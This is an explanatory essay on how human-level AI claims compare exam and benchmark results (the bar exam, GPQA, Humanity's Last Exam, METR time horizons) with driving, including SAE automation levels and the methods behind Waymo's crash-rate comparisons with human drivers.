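# Driving versus exams: how benchmarks of human-level intelligence compare embodied skills with language tasks

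## What is compared when driving is set against exams?

Debates about how close artificial intelligence has come to human ability often compare passing written exams with driving a car. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text and can now pass professional exams for which people study for years. Most teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but no machine has learned to drive with so little practice. Some people take this contrast as evidence that AI remains far from human-level intelligence. Others call the comparison unfair, either because a teenager has 17 years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson or because driverless taxis already carry passengers.

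The best-known version of this contrast comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs the start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. At the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, he asked why AI systems can pass the bar exam (the licensing test for American lawyers) and win mathematics olympiads when there are no domestic robots, no self-driving cars, and no cars that learn to drive by themselves with about 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old does. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) gets a few names wrong, but The French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun pushes back on AGI hype at India AI summit* quotes the passage in nearly the same words.

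LeCun had been making the point for years by then, though the details had changed. In an interview from his time at Facebook, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, he said a person learns to drive in 15 hours, whereas a car trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a teenager needs about 20 hours, while the best driving systems need millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of simulated trials. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun put machine training time at hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers and millions for those that learn by trial and error. These versions compare a person and a machine learning the same task.

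By 2024 LeCun was using a second task alongside driving. His slides for a January lecture (LeCun, 2024) list the 17-year-old driver, a ten-year-old who learns in one go to clear the dinner table, and a house cat that plans complex actions as reasons to think human-level AI is a long way off. On Lex Fridman's podcast that year he added the bar exam, saying that language models pass it, and so "must be smart", but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post with long extracts from the transcript, reproduces the passage. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that he repeated the pairing at Columbia University on 18 October 2024.

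The newest version of this comparison dates from 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. LeCun replied on X that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" if it still lacked "level-5 autonomous driving", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

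### Performance, practice and breadth

LeCun's contrast mixes three questions: how well a system does a task (performance), how much task-specific experience it needed to get that good (practice), and how many other things it can do (breadth). Machine-learning researchers discuss practice in terms of sample efficiency, which is higher when a learner needs less experience. LeCun reports performance for exams (the model passes) but mostly practice for driving (no car learns in 20 hours).

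The exam result looks less impressive when practice is counted on both sides. LeCun told Fridman that a language model trains on some 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 170,000 years, far longer than any law graduate prepares. Little of this text concerns law, so one could treat it as general upbringing and leave it out of the count. But then the teenage driver's childhood should be left out as well, and the model needed rather little practice aimed at the exam. Either way of counting is defensible, as long as it treats general experience the same way for the machine and the teenager.

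If we compare driving and exams on performance, the relevant evidence for driving is crash statistics, not hours of training. Currin reports that LeCun, speaking at Columbia, said existing autonomous vehicles rely on approaches that "cheat". His complaint is about how the cars acquired their skill, which matters little to a passenger who arrives safely.

LeCun cares most about practice because of how he defines intelligence. He told the Indian audience that it "is not just a collection of skills" but the ability to learn new ones very quickly, and even to manage a new task at the first attempt without training. In the same session, he said that machines already beat people on a growing number of narrow tasks, which is why he doubts that any series of tests could establish whether a machine is more intelligent than a person. On this view, passing the bar exam was never strong evidence of intelligence,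 and he mentions it to warn against being dazzled by fluent language.

I see nothing incoherent in that position, but it makes the argument depend on the 20 hours, and critics have attacked that number. One user quoted by NDTV replied that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who does think that today's systems fall short of general intelligence, agrees that comparing 30 hours of teenage practice with Waymo's training data is "apples-and-oranges", since the teenager also has life experience. Priors are what a learner brings to a task before practising it, whether innate or learned.

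A robotaxi can match people in performance without matching them in learning efficiency or breadth. If it drives its city as safely as the people around it, its driving is human-level. But engineers built it specifically to drive and trained it on more driving than any person could do in a lifetime, and it cannot clear a table or answer a question about contract law. A 17-year-old with 20 hours behind the wheel may well be a worse driver, but needed almost no practice by comparison and can do thousands of other things.

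The exam results are also impressive in large part because the model that passes the bar exam is general-purpose. Its developers trained it on broad data, and it can also write code and translate. People who cite the driving contrast often seem to reason that anything so general ought to be able to drive too. However, in his keynote the day before the Indian session, LeCun denied that even people have general intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. He called humans extremely specialised and said computers are better at chess, route planning and solving equations.

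### Benchmarks, baselines and loops

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. The bar exam was written for people, but it becomes a benchmark when researchers give its questions to a model and score the answers. A score means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a particular group of people. For the bar exam, that group might be everyone who sits it or only those who pass. For driving, it might be learners with 20 hours of practice, ordinary licensed drivers or professionals, and the same car could outperform the learners but not the professionals. "Human-level" therefore has a definite meaning only for a particular group of people, task and set of conditions.

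Exams and driving also belong to different task families, or groups of tasks that make similar demands. Language tasks, such as exam questions and computer coding, have mainly text as input and output. Embodied tasks, such as driving, require perceiving and acting in a physical or simulated world that responds to each action. In Digital Watch's transcript, LeCun says language tasks are easier for machines because language is a sequence of discrete symbols from a finite set, while the signals a robot receives are continuous and noisy. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess is easy for computers but everyday perception and movement are hard.

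Driving tests differ in whether the system's actions change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test they do, so a small steering error puts the car in a slightly odd position that makes the next decision harder. In an open-loop test, researchers score the system on recorded scenes, and a bad answer has no effect on the next scene. An exam paper is closer to an open-loop test, since the questions don't change while the candidate thinks.

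A small 2026 test called DrivingBench illustrates the difference. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* (2026) describes how three people in the San Francisco Bay Area connected general-purpose language models to a rented Toyota Corolla in a car park. A model could request the view from two cameras, the car's speed and the angle of the steering wheel. It replied with commands that specified which way and how far to steer, how fast to go, and for how many seconds. The model ran on a distant server, and while it worked out its next command, the car kept following the last one.

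The software that passed the images in and the commands out is a harness, which determines what input a model receives, which tools it has and how its actions take effect. A language model can't view the road or press the brake without one, so a poor driving result might reflect a weakness in the model or a badly designed harness. Exams need a much simpler harness, but someone still has to decide whether the model may search the web.

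### "No Level 5" and "no driverless cars"

LeCun has stated the driving half of the contrast in at least three ways: that there are no self-driving cars, that there is no Level 5 driving, and that no car learns to drive in 20 hours. The levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to what the person and the system each do while the system is on. Levels 2, 4 and 5 matter here.

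| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping with failures | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | System | Human driver | Human driver | Limited conditions |
| 4 (high) | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 (full) | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could manage |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel must supervise constantly and is still the driver, even if the car rarely needs help. At Level 4 everyone on board is a passenger. If a part fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it brings itself to a safe stop, for instance by pulling over. People may still advise the car remotely. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty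 bag and clears the car to continue.

Levels 4 and 5 share this division of labour and differ only in the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples of such a domain, traffic jams on freeways and a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled person could reasonably handle. The standard does not require it to drive in white-out snowstorms, on flooded roads or on glare ice.

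A city can therefore have many driverless taxis even if no car has reached Level 5. LeCun's November post, in which he complained that Level 5 was missing, is compatible with another user's reply, quoted in NDTV's report, that driverless cars are "taking customer rides". His February remark that "we don't even have self-driving cars" is harder to defend, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupants are not driving, and cars that automate any part of driving. LeCun may have meant only cars that learn from recordings, since he said later in the same session that training a system to imitate millions of hours of human driving does not quite work because the result is not reliable enough.

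The SAE levels of driving automation are a worse measure of intelligence than they appear. Driverless shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades at airports, on fixed courses behind barriers, and nobody considers them intelligent. A Level 3 system, which needs a person ready to take over on request, faces a much harder technical problem if it works on open roads in bad weather. Limits on where a car operates may also reflect a company's view of revenue and risk, so the absence of a service in some town is weak evidence that the car could not drive there. SAE International is explicit that levels are assigned rather than measured, because the manufacturer declares what it designed the system to do and no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Saying that no Level 5 car exists is therefore a different kind of claim from saying that an AI failed the bar exam, which has a pass mark.

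In his November comparison, LeCun treats Level 5 as something that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. The standard, however, requires a Level 5 system to drive in every condition that a typically skilled driver could manage, and a beginner with 20 hours may never have driven in snow or on a busy motorway. The beginner is still free to try, and would probably muddle through in an unfamiliar town, whereas a Level 4 taxi will not leave its mapped streets. LeCun's explanation is that people build mental models of the world that let them handle situations they have never encountered. The 20-hour figure does not measure how safely beginners handle them.

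## How do language models compare with people on exams?

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on a simulated bar exam as 298 out of 400, about the 90th percentile of human candidates. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, answered over six hours. The other half come from six essays and two longer exercises, written over another six hours. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford centre, ran the test. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for the exam.

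The same model's results on other written exams varied widely. It scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, but between the 8th and 22nd on an English literature exam for secondary-school pupils and below the 5th in programming contests. Its bar exam result, which became the best known, was one of its better ones.

### One score, four groups of candidates

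In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited score distributions for the other exams in its report but not for this one. The best lead was a footnote in a draft paper by the people who had tested GPT-4, which mentioned a percentile chart "generally available online". The best-known charts of that kind are those Illinois published until 2019 for its own, similar exam. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

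Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so the median in the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. The same 298 therefore ranks much higher among February candidates. Martínez calculated where it would rank in other groups.

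| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

He read the February and July figures off the Illinois charts, but he had to estimate the other two. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, which gives an average of 287.6 overall. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the share of first-timers who pass in New York. If a known percentage of people fall below a known pass mark, only one width fits:

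σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average below which that percentage of people score. His percentile table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points, so a score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above average, and about 62% of first-timers score lower.

The last row of the table leaves out first-time takers who failed. At the most common pass mark, 270, 31 of every 100 first-timers fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez gives 48% in his abstract and 45% in his text and tables.) The same calculation lowers GPT-4's percentile on the written half from the 42nd to the 15th.

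These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve and that anyone who scored below 135 on one half failed the whole exam, which Martínez concedes is implausible. But the direction of the change hardly depends on these assumptions, because each group he moves to leaves out more of the weaker candidates. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that he told a course for lawyers that first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, or people who pass if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. It is hard to think of a purpose for which the February candidates would be the right comparison.

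Martínez also examined the score of 298 itself. He reran the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But its accuracy varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a detailed format. Among people who passed, those results fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

GPT-4's score on the written half of the bar exam is less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking it and used no official rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland, and nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those answers received. At first, the graders also knew which essays the model had written.

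None of this contradicts LeCun's claim, which is only that language models pass. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would still have passed if its written score had been 112 instead of 140. About 95% of first-time candidates score higher than 112 on the written section.

### Who sat the harder tests?

Tens of thousands of people take the bar exam for their own reasons. Most of the tests that developers now use were built for machines, so someone has to recruit people to take them, and sometimes nobody does. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of what a language model knew. A table of human baselines from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists an expert score of 89.8% for MMLU, but that is an estimate by the people who made the test. The measured human score in the table is 34.5%, from crowd workers recruited online.

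GPQA has a better human baseline. Subject experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors found afterwards. Capable people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%.

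Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection distorts the human scores in both directions. Non-experts get 21.9% on Diamond, which is worse than guessing, because the selection removed questions they could answer. Experts should score 100% under this rule, but The Lab reports 81.2%, so the filter was evidently looser than described. The expert score is still inflated, because the experts' own answers helped to pick the questions.

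OpenAI recruited a fresh group of experts, which is a fairer test. They scored 69.7%, the source of the commonly quoted 70%. OpenAI's table lists them only as PhD-level experts, without giving their number or any time limit. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1, a 2024 model, was the first to beat them.

Models have since far exceeded that baseline. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper that introduces a harder science benchmark. Developers' own figures warrant some caution, and Epoch AI, a research institute, runs GPQA Diamond independently to check them. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent leaderboard, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because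 scores have little room left to rise.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has no human baseline. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. They first tested each question on several leading models and discarded it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then narrowed them down. The models tested in early 2025 scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Those models are long out of date, and Phan and colleagues thought that later ones might pass 50% by the end of 2025.

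"Humanity's Last Exam" presents the models' low scores as a large gap between them and human experts, while acknowledging that the scores were low partly by design. But no group of experts sat the exam. The experts in the comparison are about a thousand contributors, each of whom knew the answers to their own questions but not necessarily to the rest of the 2,500. One question concerns a small bone in the tails of hummingbirds, and another the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms. A good chemist would probably do badly on both.

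The human score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, comes from a 2025 competition that did not cover Tier 4, the hardest level. Forty people, a mixture of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, worked in teams and had four and a half hours and internet access. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems. A problem counted as solved if any team solved it, so a typical team must have done worse. But four and a half hours is short for research-grade problems, and the same people might have solved many more in a week.

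FrontierMath's Tier 4 has no equivalent comparison with people. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of its problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra is very likely better at the Tier 4 problems than almost any mathematician given an afternoon, but nobody has measured by how much, or how it compares with a specialist given a month.

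### One scale for people and models

When each benchmark has its own human group, one way to compare the groups is to put them all on a common scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this by extending a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which estimates a single capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The Lab treated groups of people as though they were models. On its scale, the average person scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored level with the domain experts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.81, between a domain expert and a committee of domain experts.

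This result depends on leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. When the Lab put them back, the average person came out more capable than the domain experts, because the two groups had taken different tests. Researchers give crowd workers common-sense questions, which are easy for people and used to be hard for models, and they give PhD holders graduate chemistry. If difficulty is measured by how badly models do, the crowd workers' results look exceptionally good. Most groups also have only two to four scores, some from very few people. One "skilled generalist" score comes from a single computer science student.

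The Lab's explanation, which is directly relevant to driving, is that a person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer an everyday question about space and time. AI models routinely solve the hard problem and fail the everyday question, so you can infer much less about a model's other abilities from one hard exam than you can about a person's.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares people and models by task length instead. It times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model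 itself may need ten minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, although it passed a bar exam that takes people twelve hours. The length of an exam is a poor guide to the length of its tasks, and the bar exam consists mostly of short ones. It has 200 questions to answer in six hours, which is under two minutes each, and GPT-4 did worse on the essays, which take about half an hour each. The comparison is loose, since METR's tasks are not legal ones.

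By 2026, models' time horizons had reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also has the least human data on its longest tasks, because it has timed people on only a few of them and relies for the rest on estimates of how long a skilled person would need. Paying several experts to spend days on each of many tasks is expensive, and some of the experts will fail.

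Failed attempts are a problem for any measure of this kind. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. The team recruited people through its professional networks and collected 733 attempts at problems from 12 families of benchmarks, but only the 495 successful attempts counted towards the human times. A problem that one person solves in an hour and two others fail to solve therefore counts as a one-hour problem. The "human" in this kind of time horizon is someone who can do the task, which on hard tasks may be a small minority even of specialists.

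### What a sound human baseline needs

In a 2025 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei and colleagues argue that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, according to a summary by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. They recommend a checklist for reporting these baselines. The Lab agrees, and its own table mixes results from thousands of crowd workers and handfuls of experts, tested under different time limits and incentives.

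*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, shows what such a checklist might contain. Developers must state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They must also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the model's conditions. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference. Very few of the baselines described above would meet all these requirements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they also fell noticeably short.

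A checklist can get researchers to report whom they tested, but they still disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. By that standard, GPT-4 was far above human level on the bar exam in 2023, since hardly any adult could pass it without studying law. Driving would be different because, in a country where most adults drive, most of the sample would already have learned the skill.

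Most recent benchmarks for scientific work compare models with specialists. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments. The researchers recruited a separate group of experts from those who had written the questions, which avoids the problem with GPQA Diamond. About three-quarters of these experts had doctorates, and they answered questions matched to their fields. Each expert answered once unaided and again with background material, as the models did.

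*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about which experiments to run, is even more demanding. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the models and the same AI coding assistant to carry out their instructions. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, so matching it means doing as well as the best of two or more well-prepared specialists, which is much harder than beating their average.

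Professional tests often come with plenty of human scores but very little information about who earned them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compares models with people who took an online course on shipping hazardous cargo. Their raw average was 88.4%, well above the pass mark of 75%, but they were an unknown mix of newcomers seeking their first certificate and experienced staff on refresher training. The bar exam comparison has the same problem, but the charts that let Martínez separate the groups there are not available here.

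### What "matches experts" licenses

A claim that a model matches experts is informative when it includes the details of the comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the best models of September 2026 answered about 95% correctly, while PhD-level scientists recruited by OpenAI answered about 70%. No plausible objection about the scientists' time limits would eliminate this large difference, but the result is much narrower than "AI is now better than scientists at science".

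One reason for caution is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of the use of language models in legal practice, argues that we must assume GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar exam questions and their answers, and complains that OpenAI did not document a check. This is not quite fair, because OpenAI says in its report that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions across its exams, and that for each exam it also scored a version without them and reported the lower result. But OpenAI published nothing about how it had assembled the training data, so outsiders cannot verify this. Even with those questions removed, a model may still benefit from what it read about very similar ones.

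Human candidates also prepare with material close to the test. Law students practise on old papers, and the shipping staff took their test immediately after seeing the course material. This is generally accepted as a way of learning the subject. The worry with models is that they may remember a particular answer they could not have worked out. A private set of questions is the best protection against this, so Phan and colleagues kept one back.

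Martínez makes the related objection that people take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 in effect takes it "open-book" because so much of its training text is stored in its parameters. This objection is weaker, since lawyers also store what they have read in memory, and GPT-4 could not look anything up either.

Saturation also limits what a test can show. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Gemini's 95.45% means 189 right and 9 wrong, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is half a question. Such a test can no longer rank the best models or measure how far ahead of the scientists they are. Mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. When experts audited Humanity's Last Exam, they disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, even after the question writers had a chance to reply. A model that scored much above 85% there would agree with the key more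 often than the experts did, and it would be hard to tell whether it knew the answers or was good at guessing what the question writers had in mind.

Even a clean and unsaturated exam measures only the abilities its questions test. The Uniform Bar Exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and Martínez notes that its multiple-choice questions are unlike anything lawyers do at work. It resembles the theory part of a driving test, because people who pass still go on to a practical stage, which for lawyers is supervised work with real clients. For a human candidate, passing is a reasonable sign of practical ability, since anyone who can learn that much law can usually learn to run a case. The Lab's point about the order in which models acquire abilities is a reason not to assume the same of models.

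When o1 beat OpenAI's experts, the company similarly cautioned that the result did not make the model more capable than a PhD holder in general. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not, on its own, suggest that a model could do research. *FrontierScience* provides some evidence of a gap between answering such questions and doing research. GPT-5.2, which got 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on the benchmark's olympiad-style questions and 25% on its research tasks, which PhD scientists wrote to resemble parts of their own work.

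## Do driverless cars drive better than people?

Researchers can compare people and driverless cars on actual driving, because police forces record crashes, governments estimate how far people drive, and American regulators make companies report their driverless cars' collisions. An exam, by contrast, stands in for the work that candidates hope to do later.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The taxis had about 180 injury crashes, compared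 with an estimate of about 1,020 for human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with an estimate of 58. These counts include injuries to people inside and outside the car, and crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo chose the method behind these figures, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They studied Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024, and counted every crash serious enough for a person to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% fewer).

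The gap varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48, but that was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 1.80, about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it estimates that it has 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers do.

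The IIHS result is not wholly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies whose cars crashed wrote the crash descriptions, often with passages blacked out. Still, the regulator can investigate a company that misreports, and Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves which crashes to count.

Decisions about which crashes to count matter a great deal, because the federal reporting order covered even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and anything that happened off public roads or under manual control. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" for 25 crashes, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308.

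Waymo's published rate of 1.28 per million miles counts the uncertain cases as crashes. Without them, the rate would fall to 0.50, which is 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 incidents would raise it to about 7.4, nearly twice the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, though it is easy to make by mistake with the raw data, because human drivers don't report scraped bumpers to a federal agency.

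### How to build a human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo records both for its own cars, but nobody does this for the general population, so researchers have to calculate the human rate from separate public sources. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), all of whom work for Waymo, describe the method behind Waymo's comparisons in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They take the crashes from police reports and the miles from state and federal estimates, then make several adjustments.

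Comparing driverless cars with people requires counting crashes the same way for both. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while people in the US drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The 3.3 figure is the right comparison for a driverless car company's crash rate, which counts the company's own cars and miles but leaves out the miles driven by the other vehicles in its crashes. Compared with 1.9, a driverless car that crashed exactly as often as people do would look more than 70% worse.

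The next adjustment removes kinds of driving that driverless taxis don't do. Scanlon and colleagues left out interstates and other highways, because the taxis then carried passengers only on surface streets. They also left out heavy vehicles and motorcycles, and used county figures instead of national ones.

Even within a county, people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones, and taxis drive more where there are more customers. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. The human benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives 90% of its miles downtown would be 5.6, even if the rate for the whole county were 3.

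The last adjustment is for crashes that never reach the police. Scanlon and colleagues rely on an estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If 32 out of every 100 injury crashes are missing, the police see 68, and the full rate is

full rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

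which is about 1.47 times the reported one. For damage-only crashes, the 60% estimate multiplies the reported rate by 2.5. But another estimate, from a study that put recording equipment in people's cars, holds that 84% go unreported, which multiplies it by 6.25. A benchmark for minor crashes can thus differ by a factor of 2.5 depending on which estimate a researcher prefers. This is a good reason to give more weight to injury crashes, and Waymo does.

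### Phoenix with and without the correction

Waymo had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix by June 2026, with 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, or about 52 in all. At the human benchmark rate of 1.95 per million miles, there would have been about 180 injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was about 71% lower.

The human rate of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles includes the 32% correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the rate is 1.33 (1.95 × 0.68), which is based on police reports alone. Waymo's rate of 0.56 is still 58% lower than that, and the correction accounts for 13 percentage points of the reduction.

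Teoh and colleagues also found a human rate of 1.33 in Phoenix, using police reports from 2021 to 2024 without correction. To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor incidents from Waymo's record instead of adding estimated crashes to the human one. They assumed, for example, that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. This lowered Waymo's rate in Phoenix to 0.25, based on only seven injury crashes.

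| Injury crashes per million miles, Phoenix | Waymo | People | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method, human crashes scaled up | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| The same, without scaling | 0.56 | 1.33 | 58% |
| IIHS method, minor Waymo crashes removed | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |

The middle row probably understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers, because it compares nearly complete reporting by the company with incomplete reporting by the public. It is useful as a lower bound.

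The correction also affects how Waymo describes its record. Waymo (2026) recently wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 on its safety page is a number of crashes, calculated as the corrected benchmark minus Waymo's injury crashes. Without the correction, the difference is about 510. Counting people instead of crashes is defensible, since each injury crash hurts at least one person, but "at least" is too strong for an estimate that depends so much on one assumption.

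Geography can matter even more than under-reporting. Removing the under-reporting correction from Waymo's benchmark for each city allows a comparison with the human rate that IIHS calculated.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
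| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

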